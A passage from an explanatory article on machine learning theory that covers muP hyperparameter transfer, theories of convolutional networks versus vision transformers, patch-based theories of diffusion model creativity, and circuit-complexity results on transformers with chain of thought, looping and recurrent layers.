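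muP does not guarantee this. In one artificial task, the learning rate that was best at widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. Real language models must therefore have some property that makes transfer work. Ghosh and colleagues looked for it by splitting the progress made at each step into two parts, one from the few directions in each weight matrix that reduce the loss most and one from all the others. In transformers trained with Adam, the leading directions produced most of the progress, and about the same amount at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models. This suggests that a few directions, which even a small model has, determine the best learning rate, while the rest account for the benefit of size.

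Muon spread its progress over many more directions than the older optimizer did. The most detailed explanation of transfer therefore fits the older optimizer better, even though learning rates transferred with both in tests.

### Whether rederiving the rules counts as keeping up

Theorists derive most of these rules by requiring that each layer's values, and the changes that one training step makes to them, keep the same typical size as the model grows. They then solve for the scaling that achieves this. Yang and Hu described a mechanical procedure for finding the infinite-width limit of almost any architecture, so a new component requires a new calculation but not a new theory. Thin-airfoil theory similarly used the same method to find the angle of zero lift for each new mean line.

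By this standard the theory has kept up. Muon appeared in 2024, and tested rules for scaling it in width and depth existed by March 2026, when developers were still adopting it. This is good evidence against the objection's conclusion that theory cannot follow a field whose designs keep changing.

The theory keeps up with changes in network design partly because its scope is narrow. It predicts how settings should change with model size, but not the final loss or which features a network will learn, and an engineer still has to find the best learning rate for the small model by trial. The derivations also need checking, as the reversal on depth between 2023 and 2025 shows. Developers can instead find the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a curve, which requires no theory.

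Many of them have used muP anyway. Kosson and colleagues list several language models whose published recipes used variants of it, including Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence about the largest laboratories is less direct. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest that xAI used muP for Grok-2, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites an earlier version of *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI employees helped write. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

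## Theories of convolutional networks and the arrival of vision transformers

Theories of convolutional networks are harder to adapt to new designs than the muP rules, because they explain the success of one architecture by properties that other architectures lack. If new designs make old theory obsolete, these theories should be the clearest example. Transformers began to displace convolutional networks in image recognition in 2020, but the theories have remained more useful than one might expect. One of their main ideas has since been used to predict individual AI-generated images.

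### Locality and weight sharing

In a convolutional layer, unlike a fully connected one, each neuron receives input only from a small patch of the image (locality), and neurons at different positions use the same weights (weight sharing).

Local connections and weight sharing both reduce the number of weights. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a fully connected layer with the same number of outputs has about 9.4 million weights. If each output depends only on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, it needs 27 weights, and the whole layer needs 82,944. If all positions also share their weights, the layer needs only 81.

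Weight sharing makes a layer equivariant to translation, meaning that if the image shifts, the outputs shift with it. Each filter is local, but outputs in later layers depend on larger areas of the image. After two layers of 3 × 3 filters, each output depends on 5 × 5 pixels. This area, called the output's receptive field, grows with every layer.

A fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional network can, by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest across positions. Theorists therefore had to explain why building in this structure helps.

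### Stability to small deformations

Two handwritten 3s rarely match pixel by pixel, because one is usually a slightly shifted or stretched version of the other. The French mathematician Stéphane Mallat looked for a way to represent images that such changes would hardly affect. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, stated this requirement as an inequality. In a slightly simplified form, it is

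‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ max|∇τ|

where Φ(x) is the representation of an image x, x′ is the deformed image, C is a constant, and τ gives the distance and direction in which the deformation moves each point. The gradient ∇τ measures how much this movement varies from place to place. A plain shift moves every point equally, so ∇τ is zero and the representation cannot change at all. A small stretch can change it only a little.

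The Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, does not meet this requirement. The strengths of the waves stay the same when the image shifts, but when an image x stretches by a fraction s, they change by about s|ξ|‖x‖, where ξ is the frequency of the wave and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image. In suitable units, a 1 percent stretch changes the representation by 1 percent at frequency 1 and by 100 percent at frequency 100, so fine detail makes the representation unstable.

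Mallat used wavelets instead, which are short waves that each cover a small area. A wavelet for fine detail responds to a wide band of frequencies, so a small change in frequency has little effect on its response. The resulting method, the scattering transform, has four steps:

1. Apply wavelets of several sizes and orientations as filters at every position in the image.
2. Take the absolute value of each response. The responses of a wavelet average to zero, so the next step would otherwise erase them.
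3. Average the results over a region, so that small shifts no longer matter.
4. Recover some of the detail lost in averaging by applying the wavelets again to the absolute values from step 2, and repeat.

Mallat's scattering transform is a convolutional network whose filters are fixed in advance. Engineers had arrived at local filters, nonlinear functions, pooling and multiple layers mostly through experiment, and Mallat's theory gave a reason for each.

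In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) compared how well a two-layer scattering network and a convolutional network with learned filters recognized handwritten digits. Only the scattering network's final classifier learned from examples, and they tried both a simple classifier and a more flexible kernel method. The table shows the percentage of errors on test images.

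| Training images | Scattering, simple classifier | Scattering, kernel method | Learned convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.21 |
| 5,000 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The fixed filters helped most when there were few training images. With 300 images, the simple classifier made about a third fewer errors than the learned network, but with 10,000 it was no longer more accurate. The kernel method was the most accurate on the full set.

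Digits are a favorable case because they differ mainly by shifts and deformations, while photographs of a thousand kinds of object differ in many other ways. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) put a learned 10-layer residual network on top of a scattering network and reached 68.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary 18-layer residual network but below the 78.3 percent of a 200-layer one. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) added much less learning, mainly a single dictionary of patterns and a small classifier. Its five best guesses included the correct label for 83.7 percent of images, compared with 79.1 percent for AlexNet and 94.1 percent for a 152-layer residual network. Stability to deformation therefore seems to explain what the early layers of a convolutional network do, but not most of what the later layers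 learn.

### Functions built from local parts

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere studied how large a network has to be. In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016), they considered functions made up of smaller functions that each take only a few inputs. One with eight inputs is

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

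Each of the seven functions h₁ to h₇ has only two inputs. An image could have this structure if edges combine into parts and parts combine into objects.

Let n be the number of inputs, ε the largest error allowed, and m the smoothness, meaning the number of times one can differentiate the function and still get a continuous result. The theorems compare a shallow network, which has one hidden layer, with a deep network whose connections match the structure of the function:

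shallow network: about ε^(−n/m) units

deep local network: about (n − 1) ε^(−2/m) units

Counting the cells in a grid gives a rough idea of where these formulas come from. To approximate a function with smoothness 2 to within 0.1, one can divide the range of each input into about 3.2 intervals, because the error shrinks with the square of the interval's width. The grid has about 3.2⁸, or 10,000, cells with eight inputs, but only about 10 with two. The shallow network needs about 10,000 units, while the deep network needs about 10 for each of the seven small functions, or 70 in total. Both figures leave out constants that the theorems do not specify. With 16 inputs, the shallow network needs about 100 million units and the deep network about 150.

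The small functions have to be smooth enough that an error in one does not grow much as it passes through the next. The deep network can have extra connections, as long as it includes the ones the function uses.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the figure for shallow networks is the best possible for arbitrary smooth functions of eight variables, and a particular function built from local parts may be easier to approximate. Poggio and colleagues therefore also gave examples of such functions for which shallow networks provably do much worse than deep ones. Their theorems concern only whether a good network exists, not whether training will find it or how many examples that would take.

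According to this theory, locality matters much more than weight sharing, since the count of 70 units holds even if all seven functions differ. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with two five-layer convolutional networks, one of which used different filters at every position. Both did much better than fully connected networks.

Later theorists have made the result much more general. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) argues that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is built from small parts in this sense, so a deep, sparsely connected network of manageable size can approximate it. The theory now depends less on convolutional networks, but it also explains less about them, because nearly any practical task qualifies and an engineer still has to find connections that suit the task.

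### A gap in the number of examples

Poggio's theorems are about the number of units a network needs, but engineers also want to know how much training data convolution can save. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the saving can be very large. Their proof had to account for how training works, because a fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one.

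They used a symmetry of fully connected networks. Suppose we apply the same rotation, in the space of all pixel values, to every training and test image. Each new "pixel" is a mixture of the old ones, and a person could no longer recognize anything. A fully connected network trained by stochastic gradient descent would do just as well as before, because its starting weights are random and favor no direction. It therefore can't be using the fact that some pixels are neighbors.

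In a simple example, each input is a list of d numbers that are all zero except for a single 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. If the network is trained on fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of new inputs have their nonzero entry in a position where no training example had one. Such an input is at right angles to every training example, so the network gives the same answer whether the entry is 1 or −1. It is therefore wrong on at least a quarter of new inputs.

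In the main theorem, each input is a list of d random numbers, and the label records whether the squares of the first half add up to more than those of the second half. A fully connected network has to learn this task as if the inputs could have been rotated in any way. Specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, or about 4.7 million for the 3,072 values in a small color image. Each label provides at most one bit, so the network needs a number of examples proportional to d². A two-layer convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples, however large d is.

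The Adam optimizer breaks this symmetry because it treats each weight separately. But a fully connected network trained with Adam would still do equally well if someone shuffled the pixels the same way in every image, so it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. Li and colleagues proved that such networks also need more examples than convolutional ones, though the gap is smaller, on the task of distinguishing two adjacent white pixels from two separated ones. In a row of 10,000 pixels, the fully connected network needs at least 1,000 examples to bring its average error down to a quarter. A convolutional network that fits its training data needs only nine examples to have a 99 percent chance of making no errors.

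These tasks are artificial, and the theorists chose them to make the difference as clear as possible. But they also labeled CIFAR-10 images by whether one color channel was stronger than another, and convolutional networks again consistently did better.

### Vision transformers

In October 2020, the same month Li, Zhang and Arora released their proof, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described a transformer for images with very little built-in structure. The vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and treats the vectors like the tokens of a sentence. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196 tokens.

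Vision transformers keep some of the locality and weight sharing of convolutional networks, because their feed-forward steps process each patch separately with the same weights. But attention connects every patch to every other from the first layer on. The network also starts without information about which patches are neighbors, and has to learn this from the images by adjusting a vector that it adds to each patch to mark its position.

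The researchers pre-trained vision transformers on three labeled image datasets, the largest of which was Google's private JFT. They then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet and measured its accuracy there.

| Pre-training images | Transformer with 86 million parameters | Transformer with 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

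When trained on 1.3 million images, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than large residual networks. A more controlled test used random subsets of the JFT collection and the same settings throughout. A small vision transformer did much worse than a 50-layer residual network that used a similar amount of computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. A larger pair of models showed the same reversal. With the full collection, vision transformers needed about a quarter to a half as much computation as residual networks to reach the same accuracy.

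This result is consistent with the theories. Li and colleagues had proved that built-in structure reduces the number of examples a network needs, which implies that a network without that structure can catch up given enough examples. The scattering experiments and the work on convolutional kernels had shown a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. The kernels beat trained networks only when the training set had a few hundred images. Mallat and Poggio had explained why convolutional structure helps, but neither had proved that other deep networks must do worse.

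The theories did not predict the result either. Li and colleagues compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, and their proof doesn't cover transformers. No theory gave the amount of data at which transformers would outperform convolutional networks, and none explains why they outperformed them instead of only matching them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggested that with enough data it can be better to learn the relevant patterns than to build them in. This would make sense if locality holds closely but not exactly for images.

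Trained vision transformers had learned some of the missing structure. Patches close together in the image usually ended up with similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads in the early layers attended only to small areas, much like convolutional filters, while others attended to most of the image. These local heads were less common in hybrid models, in which a convolutional network processed the image before the transformer, probably because the convolutional layers already did the same job. Hybrids performed slightly better than pure transformers at small sizes, but this advantage disappeared as the models grew.

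### The recovery of convolutional networks

The comparison with residual networks was weak because their design dated from 2015 and engineers had improved much else since then. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) updated a 50-layer residual network one change at a time, without adding attention. Their target was Swin, a vision transformer that engineers used for many tasks. They trained every version on ImageNet alone.

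| Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network and training | 76.1% |
| Modern training methods | 78.8% |
| Different distribution of layers | 79.4% |
| Image cut into patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Separate filter for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5% |
| Layers that widen in the middle, then larger filters (7 × 7 instead of 3 × 3) | 80.6% |
| Fewer nonlinear functions | 81.3% |
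| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |

The final accuracy in the table was slightly higher than the comparable Swin model's. Half of the total improvement came from changes in training, including more passes over the data, a newer optimizer and heavier data augmentation. Much of the apparent advantage of transformers had therefore come from how they were trained, as Lipton would have expected.

Swin restricts attention to small windows of the image, partly because attention between all patches takes a lot of computation for large images. This restriction brings locality back into the transformer. Liu and colleagues remarked that a convolutional network already has many of the properties that such designs try to recover. A theory of why locality helps should apply to Swin to some extent, although it is not a convolutional network.

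These models learned from only 1.3 million images, so the result left open whether convolutional networks would fall behind on much larger collections. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* by training NFNet, a purely convolutional design, on about 4 billion labeled images. They compared it with published results for vision transformers trained on an earlier version of the collection, which had about 3 billion images. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning and their estimates of the computing time for pre-training on the same type of chip.

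| Model | Type | Accuracy | Chip core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Extra data augmentation during fine-tuning raised the convolutional network's score to 90.4 percent. Its loss on new images fell along a smooth power law as computation increased, much as language models' loss does. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that pre-trained vision transformers are better than convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

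The comparison favors NFNet somewhat, because its designers had optimized it for this type of chip and it runs less well on others. The four scores are also so close that ImageNet may no longer distinguish between the models. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that locality becomes a handicap once data are plentiful. The residual networks that lost to transformers in 2020 seem to have had other weaknesses.

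Smith and colleagues acknowledge that vision transformers still have a practical advantage. Engineers can use much the same components for images and text, so they can build one model that handles both. This is a reason to prefer transformers even if convolutional networks recognize images equally well, but it is unrelated to the questions that Mallat, Poggio and Li tried to answer.

### Predicting what a diffusion model will draw

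Four years after the first vision transformers, a theory again relied on locality and weight sharing, this time to explain how networks create images. Each time a diffusion model removes some noise, a network called the denoiser first estimates the clean image from the noisy one. It learns to do this from training images with added noise.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, began with a known puzzle. A perfect denoiser would only ever reproduce its training images. Leaving out some rescaling, its best estimate of the clean image is an average of the training images x_i,

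estimate = Σ_i W_i x_i, where W_i is proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2v)

where y is the noisy image, v is the variance of the noise, and the weights W_i add up to 1. Suppose there are two training images, at squared distances of 2 and 4 from the noisy image. With v = 1, the nearer one gets about 2.7 times as much weight as the other. With v = 0.1, it gets about 22,000 times as much. As the noise falls, one training image takes over completely and the model produces a copy of it.

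Real diffusion models usually produce new images, so they must fail to learn the perfect denoiser. Kamb and Ganguli attributed this failure to locality and weight sharing. A local denoiser cannot compare whole images. It decides the color of each pixel by comparing the patch around it with patches from the training images:

W_i(p) is proportional to exp(−‖y_p − x_i,p‖²/2v)

where y_p and x_i,p are the patches around pixel p. Each part of the picture can now settle on a different training image, and the result is a mosaic. If four regions could choose independently among 1,000 training images, there would be a trillion possible pictures. In practice, overlapping patches have to agree, which rules out most combinations but makes the rest look coherent. With weight sharing as well, a patch can come from any position in a training image. Weight sharing without locality would allow only shifted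 copies of whole images.

These formulas predict the exact picture that a trained model will produce from a given sample of noise, and using them doesn't require training a network. The only quantity the researchers fitted to the trained models was the patch size at each stage. Patches start out large, while the model lays out the picture, and shrink as it fills in detail.

For purely convolutional models, the theory's predictions had a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 on four collections of small images, including CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces. Here r² is the share of the variation between pixels that the prediction accounts for, and 1 means a perfect prediction. These figures are for the type of network that the theory predicted best in each case. The theory also explains why diffusion models sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. In the late stages of generating an image, the patches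 are too small for the model to take into account how many limbs are already there.

Most diffusion models are not purely convolutional, and many add attention layers. When Kamb and Ganguli applied the same formulas to a model with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to about 0.77. Attention seemed to turn the mosaic of local patches into recognizable objects, an effect that a theory based on patches alone does not describe.

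This experiment measures how much accuracy a theory loses when a design changes. Adding one component raised the unexplained share from about 5 percent to 23 percent. The loss is serious, but the theory's predictions remained mostly accurate. The theory is therefore a useful starting point for models with attention, though it does not replace a theory of attention. It has succeeded only on small images and may not work as well for a large commercial image generator.

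### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Kamb and Ganguli assumed that locality comes from the architecture. Artem Lukoianov and colleagues disagreed in 2025. According to Levine and Weiss's *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), Lukoianov's group argued that the statistics of the training data fundamentally drive the variety of images a model can produce. In most photographs, neighboring pixels are much more alike than distant ones. A network could therefore learn, as some attention heads in vision transformers do, to rely on nearby pixels even if its architecture let it use the whole image.

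How long the theory will last depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If locality comes from the data, a theory based on it should apply to any network that learns well enough from photographs. If it comes from convolutional filters, the theory should become less accurate as engineers replace those filters.

Levine and Weiss tested both explanations by training several versions of a standard convolutional denoiser on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. They then gave every version the same starting noise.

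| Version of the denoiser | Pictures it produced |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers (larger receptive field) | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers (smaller receptive field) | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Image edges treated as if they wrapped around | Faces with features in the wrong places |

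All the versions learned from the same data, so data statistics alone cannot explain the differences. Levine and Weiss concluded that locality alone cannot explain them either, and that a diffusion model works well only when its architecture suits the data.

Their evidence against locality is weaker than their evidence against data statistics, because Kamb and Ganguli's theory already accounts for many of the results in the table. A larger receptive field means larger patches, and a denoiser that compares nearly whole images should copy them. Wrapping the edges around removes the only clue to where a patch belongs in the picture. The blurring caused by fewer channels is the main result that the local theory does not explain.

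A second experiment suggests that locality is not the only source of new images. Levine and Weiss trained fully connected denoisers, which have no built-in locality, on 1,000 faces. A network with 1,000 units in its hidden layers copied the training images. Networks with 500 and 100 units produced new ones, though these lost detail as the networks became narrower. Any restriction that keeps a network from learning the perfect denoiser can apparently lead to new images, and the type of restriction affects how they look.

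They also proved this for some simple cases. A model with a linear denoiser learns only the average of the data and how each pair of values varies together. Two data sets with the same values for these statistics lead to the same generated images, even if one forms two clusters and the other three. What a model learns from its data depends on its architecture, so it may not be possible to attribute locality entirely to the data or to the architecture.

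These results seem to conflict with the nearly identical pictures from different architectures that Simon and colleagues cite as evidence of universality. The amount of data may explain the difference. With only 1,000 faces, a model depends heavily on its architecture's built-in biases, whereas with many more images different architectures could learn nearly the same function. Similarly, in image recognition, the choice between convolution and attention mattered most on small data sets and hardly at all on billions of images.

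## What a transformer can compute, before and after chain of thought

Theories of convolutional networks explain why one architecture learns from fewer examples than another. Other theorists have asked which problems a transformer can solve, even with the best possible weights. In 2022 they proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only fairly shallow problems. By February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, they had proved that writing out intermediate steps removes this limit.

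### The limit on immediate answers

The proofs compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and a threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which determines how long the circuit takes if its gates work in parallel. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input length n grows and a number of gates that grows only polynomially (for example, as n² or n³). Adding, multiplying and dividing long numbers are all in TC0.

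*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers immediately after reading its input. The proof assumes that each of the network's internal values has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For an input of 2,048 tokens, 11 bits are enough to identify any position, but a few such values cannot store the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer relied on infinitely precise numbers.

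The precision assumption makes the proof fairly simple. A value with c log₂ n bits has at most n^c possibilities, so a circuit of polynomial size can look up any function of it in a table, using a depth of only three. Attention also has to add up n values, which threshold gates can do in some fixed depth a. A transformer with d layers is therefore equivalent to a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2a)d

and this does not depend on the length of the input.

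Merrill and Sabharwal attributed the limit to parallelism. The transformer processes all positions at once, which makes training fast but leaves few sequential steps. They speculated that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

The theorem has held up under other assumptions about precision. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended it to numbers whose bit length grows polynomially with input length. With a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware, the limit is tighter. For example, one common 16-bit format cannot represent 257, so a model using it cannot give exactly equal weight to 257 tokens. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought place them inside TC0.

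### Tracking five cups

Finding the final order of five cups in a shell game is probably outside TC0. The cups start in the order A B C D E, and the input is a long list of instructions for rearranging them. If the first instruction swaps the first two cups and the next swaps the second and third, the order becomes B A C D E and then B C A D E. If the two instructions are reversed, it becomes A C B D E and then C A B D E. Attention can count how often each instruction occurs, but the counts do not determine the answer, because the order of the instructions matters.

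A parallel computer can combine neighboring instructions in pairs, because two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 instructions become 512, then 256, and one after ten rounds. For n instructions, the number of rounds grows with log n, so a transformer that uses this method with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers on a long enough list.

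Theorists have good reason to doubt that a cleverer method exists. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the task with five or more cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. Circuits of fixed depth can handle four cups, but a fixed-depth solution for five would give one for every problem in NC1. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) still listed this as a conjecture.

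Chain of thought removes the obstacle. Suppose the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. Five cups have 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every case, however many instructions there are. Each pass through the network is still shallow, but every line the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from the order that earlier passes worked out.

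The model also has to find the right instruction by matching the number of lines it has written to a position in the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how attention can do this. Their construction slightly changes the standard transformer, for example by letting each layer normalize a chosen part of its input.

### How power grows with the number of steps

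*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, May 2023) studied two school exercises, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve either directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial with the length of the input. But a transformer of fixed size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, can solve them by writing out the usual steps. Feng and colleagues also proved that transformers can use chain of thought to solve a broad class of dynamic programming problems, in which a computer solves many overlapping subproblems in order.

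Two later papers established how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's appeared in October 2023, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, followed in February 2024.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
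| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every task that requires tracking a fixed set of states, including the five cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A short chain of thought adds no computational power because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel. If each step is a choice between two tokens, ten steps allow 1,024 chains, and the circuit can check them all to find the one the model would have written. A chain of 1,024 steps allows 2^1,024 possibilities, which is far too many to check.

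For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with each token it writes, a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Conversely, a Turing machine can use roughly n² + t² steps to simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can simulate any circuit by writing the output of one gate at a time.

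Both teams that ran experiments found large benefits from chain of thought. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples each of arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming problems. Three-layer models trained to write out their working were almost perfect. The working for five equations took about 500 tokens. Models trained to give only the answer mostly scored below 60 percent, even with five layers.

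In experiments by Li and colleagues, models without chain of thought usually got about 20 percent right when composing permutations of five objects, no better than guessing. Models with chain of thought solved the task. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models still did badly on the permutations, so the benefit came from reusing the written results, not from the extra information that worked examples provide during training.

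### Before the first reasoning models

Users were already prompting language models to "think step by step" in 2022, so the theory explained an existing practice. But the three papers came out 16, 11 and 7 months before o1, and they anticipated an important feature of reasoning models, that a model of fixed size can solve new kinds of problems by writing more. Merrill and Sabharwal described the number of steps as a resource comparable to time or memory.

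The theory did not predict how developers would get models to write useful chains of thought. In the experiments, researchers supplied the correct intermediate steps for every training example, whereas developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested reinforcement learning as a topic for future research. They also thought that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps was probably impractical. The theory also did not estimate how accuracy on real mathematics or programming problems would improve with longer chains.

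The 2022 theorem limits what a transformer can compute in each pass through the network, but not in the whole process of writing an answer. It applies only to a model that answers without using its own earlier output, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that the proof does not cover models that do use it. A chatbot uses its own output for every token after the first. The theorem is easy to misread as a limit on chatbots because Merrill and Sabharwal also wrote that it suggested a "potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm," and they included linear equations in their list of problems that transformers cannot solve.

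The theorem also concerns exact solutions for inputs of any length. A transformer could solve every short case, or nearly every long one, without contradicting it.

The theorem therefore remains true after chain of thought, but it now describes only part of the system. It is also still useful, since Merrill and Sabharwal used the limit on a single pass to prove one of their limits on transformers that write intermediate steps. For these reasons it has held up better than the neural tangent kernel, which describes few networks in practical use.

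### Depth that grows with the input

Engineers can also add sequential computation by using more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can track the five cups with about 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, by combining instructions in pairs. It follows that d layers are enough for lists of up to about

n = 2^((d − 9)/4)

A transformer with 32 layers could handle only about 54 instructions, but one with 80 layers could handle about 220,000. With 93 layers, as many as Kimi K3 has, it could handle about 2.1 million, twice the length of the longest text that K3 accepts. The limit may therefore not matter for large models on this task, provided that training produces suitable weights.

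Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers of different sizes on lists of up to 1,024 permutations. They recorded how long a list each network could handle with at least 95 percent accuracy. The results closely followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so 6 layers could handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the list took 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in the theoretical construction. Width helped much less. In networks with six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven permutations. On this task, training found solutions nearly as efficient as the ones the theorists had designed.

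The extra layers can share the same weights. A looped transformer can also track the cups if the number of loops grows with log n. For 1,024 instructions, that means ten loops, whereas the chain of thought described earlier takes 1,024 written steps. This is a theoretical argument for looped designs like the one reported for OpenAI's Astra.

However, looping may not reduce total computation. Merrill and Sabharwal also designed a looped transformer that decides whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. Each loop doubles the length of the paths the transformer can detect, so a network of 1,000 points takes ten loops. But the design also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which comes to a billion for 1,000 points.

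Theorists have since compared looping with chain of thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) sets an upper limit on what looping can compute by showing that circuits with depth proportional to the number of loops can simulate a looped transformer. If the number of loops grows only logarithmically with input length, a looped transformer probably cannot solve the hardest problems that a chain of thought of polynomial length can.

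Training a looped model to benefit from extra loops is a separate problem, because performance can get worse when the model runs for too long. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies how to avoid this, using a model that can detect paths of up to 3^L links after L loops, or 243 after five.

### Whether training finds the solution

If no choice of weights lets a transformer solve a problem, no training method can make it do so. A proof that suitable weights exist, however, does not show that gradient descent will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal, as well as Feng and colleagues, listed whether gradient descent finds such weights as an open question.

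*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that trained transformers need chain of thought for multiplication and for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The 2022 theorem gives no reason to expect this for parity, which is in TC0.

Amiri and colleagues therefore studied a more restricted model in which each attention head reads only one position. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), they proved that such a transformer needs a number of steps at least proportional to n to compute parity, multiply or find a median. This model is less realistic, since real attention can average over many positions, but its result for parity agrees better with what happens in training.

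These results give the length of the shortest chain that could work, but a model may write a much longer one. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a finding that longer chains were associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions. A model might write more when a question is harder or when it has made a mistake, so this finding does not contradict the theory.

The content of the chain also matters. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) calculates the highest accuracy a transformer can reach on a task without its chain, however it was trained. Replacing the chain with filler tokens or a restatement of the question lowers accuracy to this ceiling. On problems like the five cups, small transformers trained with or without reinforcement learning were perfectly accurate with a chain at every length tested and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. The paper also proves that no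 shallow computation can write a chain that raises accuracy above the ceiling, so the tokens in a useful chain have to build on one another.

### Mixing attention with recurrent layers

Recurrent layers offer another way to track the cups, because they update a memory at every token. Older recurrent networks could do this but were slow to train, since each update depended on the one before. Newer linear recurrent layers can be trained in parallel, but some of them, including an early design called Mamba, have the same TC0 limit as transformers.

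The update rule determines whether a layer can overcome this limit. Kimi K3's recurrent layers adjust their memory by a fraction β of the error for the current key. If we ignore the new value and the fading of old ones, the update multiplies the memory by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where k is the key and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the memory holds two numbers, 5 and 2, and the key is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the update replaces both numbers with their average, 3.5, so their original order is lost. With β = 2, it swaps them to give (2, 5), as the shell game requires.

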